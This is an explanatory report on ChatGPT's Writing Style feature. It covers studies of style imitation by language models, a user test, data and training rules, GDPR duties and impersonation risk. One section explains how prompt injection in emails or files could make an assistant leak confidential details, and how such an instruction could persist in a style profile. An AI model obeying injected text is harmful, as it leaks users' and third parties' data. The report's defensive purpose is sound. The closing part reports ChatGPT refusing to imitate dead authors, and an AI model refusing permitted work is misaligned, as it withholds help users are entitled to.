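METEOR's 54.7% result is a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on the metric, including the tests of SP-Refine. The comparison was easier in those tests because each draft was compared with what the person wrote for the same task, but a higher METEOR score is still poor evidence that a draft is closer to the person's voice.

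### What the models of 2025 could do

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, September 2025) is the largest test of how well models imitate ordinary people's styles. It used writing by 400 people: 100 bloggers, 100 Reddit users, 50 journalists and 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company whose emails became public after it collapsed. The models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

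For each of about 40,000 real texts, GPT-4.1 wrote a summary of the content. The model under test then received the summary and five random samples by the same author, with an instruction to write the text in that author's style. Four of the models also did the task with the summary alone. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best:

| Result | Emails | News | Forum posts | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
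| Verification accepts the draft, five samples | 96–97% | 95–97% | 50–66% | 17–21% |
| Verification accepts the draft, no samples | 85–86% | 93–94% | 49–57% | 8–10% |
| Author in the top five guesses, five samples | 56–62% | 87–93% | 26–36% | 38–44% |
| Author in the top five guesses, no samples | 27–29% | 84–88% | 19% | 16–20% |
| Author in the top five guesses, real text | 80% | 95% | 90% | 96% |
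| GPTZero takes the draft for human, five samples | 14–54% | 0–31% | 0–21% | 0–19% |

The 96% score for emails is weaker evidence of imitation than it looks, because drafts written without any samples scored 85%, only about 11 percentage points lower. The verification software compared each draft with the email that its summary came from, so the two had the same content.

In the more informative guessing test, a classifier named the five most likely authors of a draft out of everyone in that group. For GPT-4o's emails, the five included the right person 29% of the time without samples and 60% with them, compared with 80% for real emails. The samples therefore closed about 60% of the gap for emails, compared with 28% for blogs and 12% for forum posts. Email still had the highest share after allowing for shared content, which is encouraging for a feature that learns from Gmail.

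Wang and colleagues concluded that the models struggle with informal writing, but their measures gave conflicting results. Verification rejected four out of five blog imitations. The researchers also counted features such as word types and punctuation, and checked whether each draft was closer to the right author's usual pattern than to other authors' patterns. This was true of 83% of the blog imitations in a subset they tested and 82% of real blog posts, so by this measure the imitations matched the author about as well as the real posts did.

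GPTZero's results depended heavily on which model wrote the text. It classified 54% of Gemini's emails as human but only 17% of GPT-4o's. The researchers suspect that GPTZero's makers tuned it to catch GPT models. GPTZero classified real texts as human at least 99% of the time.

Two of the follow-up experiments are relevant to retrieval. Raising the number of samples from two to ten hardly changed the scores. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new email made the scores much worse. The right author appeared among the top five guesses 36% of the time, down from 69% with random samples. This experiment used a smaller set of emails, so the 69% differs from the figure in the table. The researchers think that samples on one topic show too little of the author's range. The result conflicts with Patel and colleagues' finding that relevant samples helped slightly, although the two studies used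 different measures. Still, it suggests that a system that searches a mailbox only by topic could be choosing its examples badly.

There were no human readers in this study, and all six models are now several generations old.

### The same mailboxes in a forensic test

Zeng and Nini also used Enron emails and GPT-4o but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used writing from 76 Enron employees, 46 writers of text messages and online chats, and 60 Twitter users. In each group, they picked one person at random and had GPT-4o rewrite that person's text in the style of others in the group. They tried four prompting methods, ranging from a one-sentence instruction to having the model draw up several plans, vote on them, write five versions and vote again.

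Six verification methods then gave each imitation a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the evidence favours a single author, negative if it favours two, and near zero if it is inconclusive. The great majority of results were negative. The evidence against a single author was strongest for the tweets and weakest for the emails. The elaborate prompts worked no better than the one-sentence instruction.

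The difference in content probably explains much of the disagreement with the 2025 study. In that study, each imitation had the same content as the real email beside it. In Zeng and Nini's test, all the imitations within a genre shared content taken from someone else, so the subject could not help them pass as the real writer's. An office user's situation falls between the two, because a new email has new facts but familiar clients and projects.

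Zeng and Nini also found a likely stylistic cause. GPT-4o's imitations had a more varied vocabulary than the real authors' texts and were less repetitive. People reuse phrases far more than they realise, so a model that varies its wording sounds less like any particular person.

The test leaves out some of the habits readers notice first. The emails came from a version of the collection without signatures or routine greetings and closings. The researchers also removed emojis from the messages and tweets and converted the tweets to lower case. Sign-offs and capital letters are two of the three habits OpenAI mentioned when it announced Writing Style. The forensic results therefore don't cover some of the easiest habits to copy, though a colleague reading a real draft would see them.

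### Whether newer models do better

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models from around the end of 2025 on Amazon product reviews. From 2,144 reviewers, they picked the 100 with the most consistent styles. Each model read three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and wrote a new one about a different type of product. Each model wrote 400 reviews, using two sets of samples per reviewer and two prompts for each set: a simple one and a longer one that listed aspects of style and forbade copying.

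The researchers used LUAR to measure the distance (1 minus similarity) between each imitation and the reviews it was based on. They counted an imitation as successful if its distance was below 0.2648, the threshold that best separated pairs of real texts by the same author from pairs by different authors. The chosen reviewers' own reviews all passed this test, because the researchers had selected only reviewers whose reviews did.

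| Model | Imitations that passed | Sentences copied exactly, simple prompt | Sentences copied exactly, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 | 2 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 | 47 |

Gemini led largely by plagiarizing. Gupta and Ishihara found 58 exact repeats when they compared the same people's real reviews with each other, and more than ten times as many in Gemini's imitations. Gemini kept copying even when the longer prompt included an instruction not to. GPT 5.2's imitations, by contrast, were further from the target author on average (a distance of 0.449) than a typical review by a different person (0.371).

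Most of the other models reused their author's phrases less than the author did, which matches the forensic finding about repetition. This complicates the design of a feature like Writing Style. A rule against copying from old emails would help keep the £400 from an old quote out of a new email, but it could also block "Quick one:", a phrase that makes Marta's emails sound like her.

These results add to the 2025 evidence that models imitate informal writing badly, and they show that text with a high similarity score should be checked for copying. Gupta and Ishihara did not test email, so their results don't change what is known about it. If anything, the low pass rates overstate the models' ability, because the study used only people with consistent styles, who turned out to be easier to imitate. Having a style very different from other people's made no reliable difference to how easy someone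 was to imitate.

A test by Maier and colleagues in May gave much better results with slightly newer models. They used the letters, apologies, vows and other texts from the study of 81 writers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each saw one text by a participant and wrote 324 new ones from the participants' notes. The average LUAR similarity to another text by the same person, which the models had not seen, was:

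- 0.498 for drafts by an older OpenAI model, o4-mini, with no sample
- 0.546 for the same drafts after the participant had edited them
- 0.643 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.649 for GPT-5.5, each with one sample
- 0.701 for two unaided texts by the same person

GPT-5.5 closed about three-quarters of the gap between a generic draft and the participant's own writing. In 79% of the tasks, its version was closer to that writing than the participant's edited version was.

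Some of that gain may not come from imitation. Maier and colleagues didn't have GPT-5.5 write without a sample, so its ordinary style may already have been closer to human writing than o4-mini's was. The drafts were also still detectable. Given one human text and one by GPT-5.5, a classifier that had never seen that writer's work would rank the AI text as more machine-like about 93% of the time. Using length alone, it would do so 88% of the time, because GPT-5.5's drafts were so similar in length. Claude's drafts were slightly easier to detect (95%) even though length barely helped, so the classifier was detecting a real difference in style.

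Two studies used the same version of LUAR, but OpenAI's models scored 0% in one and three-quarters in the other. The newer model and different kinds of text probably account for some of the difference, but the pass mark for the product reviews was also very strict. In the second study, two letters by the same person were on average 0.299 apart, so a typical pair of genuine letters would have failed the product-review test.

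### What fine-tuning on one author achieves

The best imitations on record come from fine-tuning. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared three language models with 28 writers, nearly all from creative-writing master's programmes, at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. The same writers then judged the excerpts without knowing which were AI-generated. They preferred the human imitation in 82.7% of cases when the models had only a prompt, but preferred the AI imitation in 62% when the models had been fine-tuned on an author's complete works. A separate group of 131 ordinary readers preferred the AI's writing both with and without fine-tuning.

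*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports the same reversal, with separate results for style and quality. Among expert readers, the odds ratio was 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style and 1.87 for quality of writing, where 1 would mean no preference and anything higher favours the AI. Both papers had 28 judges with the same training, so they probably draw on the same experiment and shouldn't count as two confirmations.

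A novelist's life's work is much longer and more polished than most people's sent mail, so an ordinary mailbox might not train a model nearly as well. OpenAI probably doesn't fine-tune a model for each Writing Style user, so the fine-tuning results matter here mainly as a contrast, and the 82.7% result against the prompted models is more relevant.

### Whether people can tell

Most of these results come from software, which can detect differences that no reader would notice, but human judges don't always rate the imitations higher. For *HyperStyler* (2026), annotators saw an original text and a rewritten one and chose which was closer to a target author's style. GPT-5.4's rewrites scored 0.47, and those of the paper's own specialised system scored 0.61. If the scores are shares of the choices, annotators chose GPT-5.4's rewrites slightly less often than the originals, so overall they judged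 the rewrites no closer to the author's style.

Unlike those annotators, a client reading an email isn't setting out to compare styles, but may have years of the writer's emails to compare it with. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an earlier study, IMPersona, in which people chatted with an AI that was imitating someone they knew. The two best predictors of whether they would detect the imitation were how often they texted that person and how much they had used AI before. Imitations based on samples in the prompt worked poorly, even with large models.

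Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, ran a similar contest in November with a better-equipped system, which imitated one of the researchers using retrieval from ten years of that person's messages. Twenty friends and colleagues each chatted with the researcher and the system at the same time and had to say which was the real person. Thirteen got it right. In ten other rounds, judges compared the system with friends of the researcher doing their own impressions, and took the system for the real person seven times.

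Wellyanto and colleagues point out that neither result differs reliably from guessing. The results also cover only one target, but they are still better than the older studies would suggest. Judges also have more chances to catch an impostor in a chat than in a finished email, because they can ask follow-up questions.

### How far this applies to Writing Style

None of these studies tested Writing Style, so they don't show how accurate it is. All the models they tested are also older than the GPT-6 models that ChatGPT Work now uses. The worst results may no longer hold, since GPT-5.5's letters were much closer imitations than GPT 5.2's reviews, although much of that difference may be due to the different tests.

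Some of the patterns in these studies will probably hold longer than the exact figures. A user can expect better imitations in client emails than in Slack messages, because email did best or was hardest to reject in both studies that compared it with informal writing. No study used Slack messages, but text messages are probably the closest equivalent. Thousands of old emails may help less than a user might expect, unless ChatGPT picks varied samples or builds a good style profile from them.

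The task in these studies is also harder than what most users need. A draft that software can recognise as AI-written may still be good enough to confirm a delivery date, and the user can fix an odd phrase before sending it. Users who wonder whether their colleagues would notice the AI's involvement can learn more from a small test of their own than from any of these figures.

### A test with 20 pairs

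The test needs 20 pairs of messages. In each pair, the user wrote one message and ChatGPT drafted the other from the same facts. A colleague who knows the user's writing tries to pick the one the user wrote.

1. The user writes 20 ordinary messages somewhere that ChatGPT can't read, or takes old ones from an account that isn't connected.
2. For each message, the user gives ChatGPT a bare list of the facts, without any of the original wording, and asks for an email or Slack message in their style. They keep the first draft unedited.
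3. A coin toss decides which message comes first in each pair.
4. The colleague, who has not seen any of the messages before, makes a choice for all 20 pairs and learns the score only at the end.

Keeping the originals away from ChatGPT is essential because it could otherwise find the real message and copy it. Maier and colleagues made a similar mistake in their first attempt by letting the models see the text they would later use for scoring. The imitations looked better then than they did after the researchers corrected the mistake.

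A colleague who can't tell the difference has a one-in-two chance on each pair. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers. The number with exactly 15 right is 15,504, and for 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 right it is 4,845, 1,140, 190, 20 and 1. The chance of 15 or more by pure guessing is therefore:

21,700 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 2.07%

So a score of 15 or more is good evidence that the colleague can tell the messages apart. Guessing is just as unlikely to produce a score of 5 or less, which would mean that the colleague can tell them apart but thinks ChatGPT's messages sound more like the user than the user's own messages do.

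A score near 10 is much harder to interpret, because 20 pairs are too few to reveal a modest ability:

| How often the colleague can really pick the right message | Chance of scoring 15 or more | Chance of scoring 10 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 2.1% | 58.8% |
| 60% | 12.6% | 24.5% |
| 70% | 41.6% | 4.8% |
| 80% | 80.4% | 0.3% |

A colleague who is right 60% of the time in the long run has about a one-in-four chance of scoring 10 or less out of 20. The 95% confidence interval for a score of 10 runs from a true rate of about 27% to about 73%. With 50 correct out of 100 pairs, the interval would narrow to about 40% to 60%, which would rule out all but a slight ability to tell the difference.

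The colleague may also be tired or inattentive. A second round of 20 new pairs, with Writing Style turned off, would help check this. If the colleague scores 18 with ordinary ChatGPT drafts and 11 with the personalised ones, the feature is probably making the drafts more like the user's writing. If both scores are near 10, the colleague may not know the user's writing well enough to be a useful judge.

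## What happens to the emails, messages and files it reads?

OpenAI has not published data rules specific to Writing Style. Its general rules for connected apps, which cover access, Memory, training and deletion, presumably apply because the feature reads mail and files through the same connections. They give less guidance on anything Writing Style creates, such as a style profile.

### What the user authorises

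Connecting Gmail gives ChatGPT access to the whole account, including messages from the user's bank and doctor, even though the user may only want it to learn from emails to clients. According to OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can retrieve anything the user's account already has permission to open. In a large company, that may be more than anyone intended. For example, it would include a salary spreadsheet that someone shared with all staff by mistake years ago.

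A separate setting controls when ChatGPT asks before using its access. OpenAI lists four options: always ask, read without asking, take low-risk actions without asking and, for some apps, take any action without asking. Personal accounts start on the low-risk option. When OpenAI extended that default to new health connections in September, it said ChatGPT could use the data without asking each time but would still ask before a sensitive action, such as emailing a training plan to a running partner. If Writing Style works the same way, a user who has never changed this setting won't see a prompt each time ChatGPT reads their old emails. Choosing "Always ask" should make ChatGPT ask each time, but it doesn't limit what ChatGPT can read.

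ChatGPT also sends information to the connected service. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, this may include relevant parts of the conversation, relevant memories, the user's IP address and an approximate location. Unless the source prohibits it, ChatGPT can also use what it has read in an app to word a web search, so a client's name could pass from an email into a search query.

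OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* says that OpenAI may store messages and task context in the cloud even when the work runs locally. Running Work in the desktop app therefore does not guarantee that emails stay on the user's computer.

### Whether ChatGPT keeps a copy of the mailbox

Until the summer of 2026, ChatGPT sometimes stored a copy of a connected account, indexed for fast searching. In June, Digital Applied (2026) quoted OpenAI's help page on Google apps, which still included the warning that ChatGPT "may create an indexed copy and sync the content from that app".

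That statement is now out of date. OpenAI has since ended syncing, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). On 10 August it stopped individual users from setting up new synced connections, and on 14 August it disabled their existing ones and began deleting the synced data. Administrators could still set up syncing for their whole company until 16 October, when OpenAI retired that option too. OpenAI directed Enterprise and Edu customers to the real-time apps for Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams, which fetch content when ChatGPT needs it.

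OpenAI's help page on Google apps changed along with the product. In August, OpenAI wrote there that an ordinary connection does not automatically create a personal synced index. By November, the page no longer mentioned an index. Some other OpenAI articles still describe syncing as available, including the introduction to connected apps and an older guide to the index of Teams messages. The October notice is later and more specific, so it should take precedence.

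Because real-time access doesn't rely on a stored index, ChatGPT should be unable to fetch an email after Marta deletes it, or a file after a colleague withdraws her access. This helps protect privacy, but anything ChatGPT fetched earlier may still be in a chat.

OpenAI announced Writing Style after it had ended individual syncing, so it is unlikely to have built the feature on the synced indexes. OpenAI could still keep separate writing samples or a short profile, since neither would be a synced copy of the account.

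### What may enter Memory

When Memory is on, ChatGPT may remember relevant information from a connected app, unless the app or source prevents it. After reading Marta's email about the lighting quote, it might remember that Ruth is a client. It might also remember that Marta writes short emails, which is a small part of a style profile. OpenAI's rules for Memory are the same for both kinds of detail.

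Users can inspect only part of Memory. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary they see is a high-level view and may leave out details that are less relevant or that come from sources ChatGPT doesn't display individually. The list of sources below an answer can also be incomplete. If Marta finds nothing about her writing in the summary, ChatGPT may still have stored something about it.

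OpenAI has not said whether Writing Style depends on Memory. Turning Memory off may stop ChatGPT from learning a user's style, or it may stop only the other kinds of personalisation.

### What disconnecting does and does not remove

Disconnecting an app stops ChatGPT from reading that account in future. It does not delete what ChatGPT has already put somewhere else, so a user who wants everything gone has several jobs to do:

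| Action | Effect | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect an app account | Ends future access through that account | Chats, saved files, the Memory summary and saved memories |
| Delete a chat | Schedules the chat for permanent deletion within 30 days | Any separate memory that ChatGPT saved from it |
| Delete a saved memory | Stops ChatGPT from using it to personalise answers | The chat or email it came from, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
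| Choose "Don't mention this again" | Reduces later references to the detail | The original source |
| Turn Memory off | Stops ordinary personalisation from Memory | Past chats and the app connection |

OpenAI can keep a chat for longer than the 30 days if security or the law requires it, or if it has already unlinked the chat from the user.

If Marta deletes a memory while Gmail is still connected, ChatGPT may find the same detail in her mail again, so she should disconnect Gmail first. She should also check for other connected accounts, because disconnecting her work Gmail leaves her personal one connected. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, uninstalling a plugin can disconnect every account connected through it.

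These leftovers make it harder to interpret the test suggested earlier, disconnecting Gmail to see whether the imitation gets worse. If ChatGPT still writes like Marta afterwards, it may be using a stored profile or old drafts in her chat history.

### Training rules by plan and source

By default, OpenAI does not train its models on content from Business, Enterprise or Edu workspaces, including what ChatGPT reads through apps. OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026) does not cover content that the company processes for business customers. Those customers' agreements with OpenAI govern that content instead, so an employee who wants to know the exact terms has to ask their employer.

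Two rules overlap on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Under the general rule, OpenAI may train on information from connected apps if the user has left "Improve the model for everyone" on. OpenAI has a narrower rule for Google apps. Even with that setting on, it does not train its generalised models on data taken directly from Gmail, Calendar or Drive, or on anything derived from that data, except when:

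- the user submits the conversation as feedback, for example with a thumbs up
- the user copies, pastes or uploads the Google data into a chat
- ChatGPT includes the data in its response.

Suppose Marta has a Plus subscription and has connected Gmail and Slack. She asks for an email to Ruth about the installation. ChatGPT reads her old email about the lighting quote and a colleague's Slack message about the printer, then writes a draft that uses both. Taken together, the two rules give these answers:

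| Can OpenAI train on it? | Setting on | Setting off |
|---|---|---|
| The old email, as ChatGPT read it in Gmail | No | No |
| The colleague's message, as ChatGPT read it in Slack | Yes | No |
| The £400 from the old email, if ChatGPT repeats it in the draft | Yes | No |
| Another old email that Marta pastes into the chat | Yes | No |
| The Gmail content in a chat that Marta rates with a thumbs up | Yes | Unclear |

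"Yes" means that OpenAI's rules allow it to train on the text, though it may not actually do so. The answer for Slack is slightly uncertain because OpenAI says some apps have extra restrictions on training, but Google is the only one it names among personal apps. SharePoint would get the same answer as Slack.

The last answer is unclear because two of OpenAI's statements conflict. OpenAI lists feedback as an exception to the Google rule, but it also promises not to use app data to improve its models when the setting is off, even if the data appears in a conversation. A user who has turned the setting off and wants to be certain can avoid rating these drafts.

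For Writing Style, the most important exception is the one for ChatGPT's responses, because every draft is a response. OpenAI could train on a draft if the setting were on, even if the draft took nothing from Marta's old emails but her writing habits. A style profile drawn from Gmail would probably count as derived data, so the rule should keep the profile itself out of training, but it doesn't protect the same habits once they appear in a draft.

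This partly answers the suspicion in Stuff's report that OpenAI might collect people's writing styles as training data. OpenAI's rules forbid the most direct way of doing this with Gmail and Drive, but allow it with Slack on a personal plan unless the user has turned the setting off.

Memory raises a similar problem. OpenAI may train on remembered information from personal accounts when the setting is on. The narrower rule should protect a memory that came from Gmail, but only if OpenAI tracks where each memory came from, and it doesn't say whether it does.

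The August version of the Google rule covered only training. By November, OpenAI had added that it does not use the data to target or serve advertisements. The same three exceptions follow that promise, so on a literal reading it doesn't cover Google data that appears in ChatGPT's response.

### What administrators can control

New apps are generally off by default in Enterprise and Edu workspaces and on by default in Business ones, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. A firm on the Business plan that has never checked these settings may therefore already let its staff connect Gmail and Slack. Enterprise and Edu administrators can also set access by role, for example by letting the sales team, but not the people who handle grievances, connect Gmail.

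Some apps have separate switches for reading and writing, so an administrator can let ChatGPT read files but not change them. Another setting lists the email domains whose accounts staff can connect to the workspace. Employees can't link their personal mail if the company lists only its own domain, but they can link an account from any domain if the list is empty.

For a few apps, Enterprise customers may be able to block particular content as well:

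| App | What an administrator can block | What these controls can't block |
|---|---|---|
| Google Drive | Whole shared drives, or users' own My Drive files | Single folders or files |
| SharePoint | Site collections, or files with chosen sensitivity labels | |
| Microsoft Teams | Whole teams, or teams with chosen labels | One-to-one, group and meeting chats |
| Outlook | Messages with chosen labels | |

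OpenAI doesn't describe an equivalent for Gmail or Slack, although it named both in the Writing Style announcement. It seems a company can allow or block Slack as a whole, but can't use these controls to keep ChatGPT out of one confidential channel that an employee belongs to.

OpenAI's guide for administrators doesn't mention a switch for Writing Style either. Administrators could stop the feature by turning off Work or the apps it learns from, but staff would lose everything else those tools do.

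What an employer can see also depends on the plan. On the Business plan, administrators do not automatically get access to members' private chats. In eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces, authorised administrators can use OpenAI's Compliance Platform, whose records can include the requests ChatGPT sent to an app and information about the responses. If ChatGPT searches an employee's mailbox for writing samples, some of what it finds could end up in these records. How long the records last depends on the company's settings and on what it has exported. ChatGPT's new locked chats remain in the compliance logs, so an employee can't use them to hide a conversation.

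### What OpenAI has not stated

Antipov's questions about Writing Style remain open, and TIC's en la Web added another on 10 September: how long OpenAI would keep what it learned. OpenAI's later help articles on Work, Memory and administrator controls do not mention the feature, and the general rules offer only partial answers:

| Open question | Nearest general rule |
|---|---|
| How many emails, messages and files does it read? | For Google apps, ChatGPT can access what it needs for the user's requests. OpenAI gives no number or date range. |
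| Does it keep a separate style profile? | Memory can hold preferences drawn from connected apps. OpenAI doesn't mention a separate profile. |
| How long does it keep one? | A saved memory normally stays until the user deletes it. A profile outside Memory might follow another rule. |
| Can the user view or correct it? | Users can edit the Memory summary, but it may be incomplete. |
| Does disconnecting the source delete it? | Disconnecting does not delete memories, so a profile might survive too. |

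The third and fifth questions matter most to someone changing jobs. An employee who connected a work mailbox to a personal account could lose access to the mailbox but keep the style profile learned from it. The profiles that Patel and colleagues tested included quoted evidence for each habit, so a profile like that could hold sentences from confidential emails long after the employee had left. The former employer would have little to worry about if the profile contained only descriptions such as "starts small updates with 'Quick one:'".

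A user may learn something by asking ChatGPT what it knows about their writing. A reply that it has no profile would be weak evidence that none exists, because the model may not have access to everything the service stores.

### People who did not agree to it

Most of the people whose writing is in Marta's accounts have never agreed to let ChatGPT read it. Her inbox is full of messages from Ruth, Tom and Dan, and her colleagues write most of what she sees in Slack. ChatGPT needs only Marta's own writing to learn her style, but connecting her accounts also gives it access to what other people wrote, and even her own replies quote their emails.

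OpenAI requires authorisation from the account holder but not from the people who write to them. Those people can't protect themselves through their own settings either. Even if one of Marta's colleagues turned off training in his own ChatGPT account, his Slack messages could still become training data through hers.

To protect people outside the conversation, OpenAI says it tries to remove personal identifiers from training data where possible and trains its models to decline requests for private information about real people, such as addresses. These safeguards make a future model less likely to give Ruth's phone number to a stranger, but they don't stop ChatGPT from reading her emails or remembering details about her for Marta.

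European data-protection law treats private and business use differently. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to a "purely personal or household activity" under Article 2, and its preamble gives private correspondence as an example. A person who uses Writing Style for letters to a sister would normally be exempt, so they would not need the sister's permission under that law. The exemption does not cover OpenAI, because under the preamble the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for such activities.

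Marta's client emails are for business, so she couldn't claim the exemption for them even if she used a personal ChatGPT account. Under the GDPR, her company would be the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the personal data. (The UK has kept very similar rules.) The company would need one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Consent is one, but asking every correspondent for it would be impractical. The company would more likely rely on its legitimate interests, which means weighing the value of faster, better drafts against the interests and rights of the people whose data is in the inbox. It must also tell people how it uses their data.

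The duty in Article 5 to use no more personal data than the purpose requires may be the hardest to meet. The feature doesn't need ten years of client correspondence to learn how someone signs off an email. A company could make a better case that it meets this duty if it connected only a few suitable sources and excluded accounts that hold grievances or medical notes. Article 9 gives health information extra protection, and a legitimate interest is not enough to justify using it.

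Under Article 28, a company that has an outside firm process personal data on its behalf must have a contract with specific terms. Those terms would normally be in OpenAI's agreements with its business customers. Personal plans come under the ordinary privacy policy, so an employee who connects a work mailbox to a Plus account may leave the employer without the contract it needs. TIC's en la Web similarly warns suppliers against connecting a client's mail without clear terms. It recommends that firms write down which accounts to leave out, such as those of clients, personnel departments and senior managers.

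Article 35 of the GDPR may also apply to an employer introducing Writing Style for all its staff. It requires a written assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk to people. Whether the feature meets that threshold would depend on whose messages it reads and what it stores. The assessment would be hard to complete without answers from OpenAI about the profile.

### When a file contains instructions

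A language model receives the user's request and the texts it retrieves as one stream of words, and it can't always distinguish instructions from other text. An attacker can exploit this by writing an instruction into an email or shared file, a technique security researchers call prompt injection. If an assistant follows the instruction, it may do something the user never asked for, such as adding confidential details to a reply.

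A user's own sent messages are safer than most material because an attacker would have to get text into something the user had written, though quoted replies and documents with several authors make that easier. An attack could last longer if a hostile instruction got into a saved style profile, because it might then affect every draft until someone found it, rather than only the requests that retrieve one old email.

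The harm an attack can do depends largely on what ChatGPT is allowed to do next. If Marta reads each draft before sending it, she has a good chance of noticing a strange sentence. Tasks that start when a Gmail message arrives are riskier, since a stranger can trigger one by sending an email. Users can limit such a task to certain senders or subjects. If the task reaches an action that needs approval, it pauses until the user has reviewed that action.

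OpenAI uses testing, monitoring, access controls and several layers of safeguards against prompt injection, but tells administrators that these measures do not eliminate the risk. It also offers a Lockdown Mode, which it says limits ChatGPT's access to the web and external services, giving an attacker fewer ways to get data out. The mode may also limit the connected apps that Writing Style needs.

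For most users, the approval settings are the easiest protection to adjust. Some apps offer "Allow all actions", which lets ChatGPT act without further confirmation, but OpenAI warns that this setting carries elevated risk. Writing Style only needs to read old messages, so a user can choose "Allow read actions" instead and have ChatGPT ask before it sends anything.

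## Does the feature make it easier to impersonate someone?

Writing Style probably makes impersonation only slightly easier. Anyone who has a few of Marta's emails can already paste them into a chatbot and ask for another in the same style, so the feature mainly saves time. The largest added risk is that an intruder gets into a ChatGPT account already connected to her mail.

### Marta, a client and an intruder

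When Marta uses Writing Style for her own email to Ruth, she isn't impersonating anyone, because the message comes from her address and she decided what it should say. She could have got a similar draft by pasting three old emails into ChatGPT.

Her client Tom also has a few years of her emails, which he is entitled to read. He could paste some into any capable chatbot and get a passable imitation. A bigger archive would not help him much, since Wang and colleagues found that going from two samples to ten hardly improved the results. OpenAI presents Writing Style as a way to learn the user's own voice and has not announced an option to imitate somebody else, so if Tom set it up, it should write like Tom. If he sent the message from his own address, that would also identify him.

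An intruder who steals the password to Marta's mailbox already has her address, her contacts, her unfinished conversations and thousands of writing samples, so Writing Style adds almost nothing.

The risk is different if someone steals her ChatGPT account. If she has connected Gmail and Slack, the intruder can ask for a message in her voice without reading any of her mail, and ChatGPT can fill it with facts from both services. ChatGPT may also be able to send the message. Approval prompts don't protect her, because the intruder answers them. Most of this danger comes from the connected apps, though, which were available before September.

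To look for signs of such a break-in, users can check the security history that OpenAI added to ChatGPT's settings on 25 September. It lists recent sign-ins and changes to security settings, with the time, location and device.

### Are the user's own accounts a safeguard?

According to the setup screen that Stuff reproduced, Writing Style uses the user's connected apps to draft in "your voice". People can connect only the accounts they can sign in to, so a stranger can't point Writing Style at Marta's private mailbox. But someone who can sign in to an account may not have written what is in it, so the voice ChatGPT learns may not be their own.

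Shared mailboxes are the clearest example. According to OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can read a shared or delegated mailbox and send plain-text email from it if the user's Microsoft permissions and the workspace settings allow it. OpenAI did not name Outlook when it announced Writing Style, so it is unclear whether the feature learns from Outlook. If it does, an address such as "info@" that three people answer would probably produce a blend of their styles.

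Assistants who write for executives are a harder case. Suppose Marta lets her assistant, Leo, manage her mailbox. If Leo's ChatGPT learned from her sent mail, it would give him drafts in her voice. She may want that, as people have had assistants write their letters for centuries. But it would be a problem if Leo used it for a message she had not authorised, such as a reference for himself. His access would be the same in both cases, so ChatGPT would have little basis for telling them apart.

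With Microsoft's "send as" permission, Leo's message appears to come from Marta alone, while "send on behalf" shows both names. A company that wants clients to know who is writing can grant only "send on behalf". If Leo writes half the messages in Marta's sent folder, her Writing Style may also pick up his writing habits.

Shared documents can cause accidental imitation. According to Chico State, the SharePoint connection includes files other people have shared with the user. A trainee whose folders are full of the director's reports might therefore get drafts that sound like the director. OpenAI could reduce all these problems by learning only from messages the user personally sent and documents they typed themselves, but it has not said whether it does.

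### OpenAI's rules on impersonation

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on 20 November, forbid using its services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". The policies do not define impersonation. A separate rule bans using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. It gives a photorealistic image and a voice as examples. Because "voice" appears beside "image", it almost certainly means the sound of someone speaking. The rule does not mention writing style, although its examples do not rule it out.

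OpenAI's older guidance is more specific. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), written for a product that came before ChatGPT Work, bans impersonating people or organisations "without consent or legal right". Under that wording, Leo is allowed to write as Marta if she has agreed to it, but Tom and the intruder are not. OpenAI evidently accepts ghostwriting, since its *Political campaigning restrictions* allow campaigns to use ChatGPT to draft speeches that a person will deliver, though the impersonation rules still apply.

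The 2025 guidance also bans "misrepresenting or concealing the role of AI technology in tasks or interactions". This rule appears in a list of scams and other misleading activities, so it is probably about bots that pose as people. Read strictly, it might also cover Marta if she sends an AI draft without mentioning the AI, but OpenAI is very unlikely to have meant that, since the feature's purpose is to make drafts sound like the user.

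All these rules are hard to enforce while ChatGPT is writing, because a fraudulent email about a delivery can look just like an honest one. OpenAI relies partly on finding abusers afterwards and banning them. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (October 2025) described fraud networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that had used its models for scam scripts, translation and impersonation. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) covered a later round of bans in February, including bans on accounts that posed as law firms and US officials. A ban would be less useful against someone who had hijacked Marta's account, because Marta would be the one to lose access.

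### The refusal to copy famous authors

ChatGPT is stricter about novelists. On 15 July 2026 the research outlet No Latency published an audit of 35 responses from five chatbots. *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors in that audit but would still imitate dead ones. By 27 July, when the technology site Ars Technica ran its own tests, ChatGPT was refusing to imitate dead authors as well.

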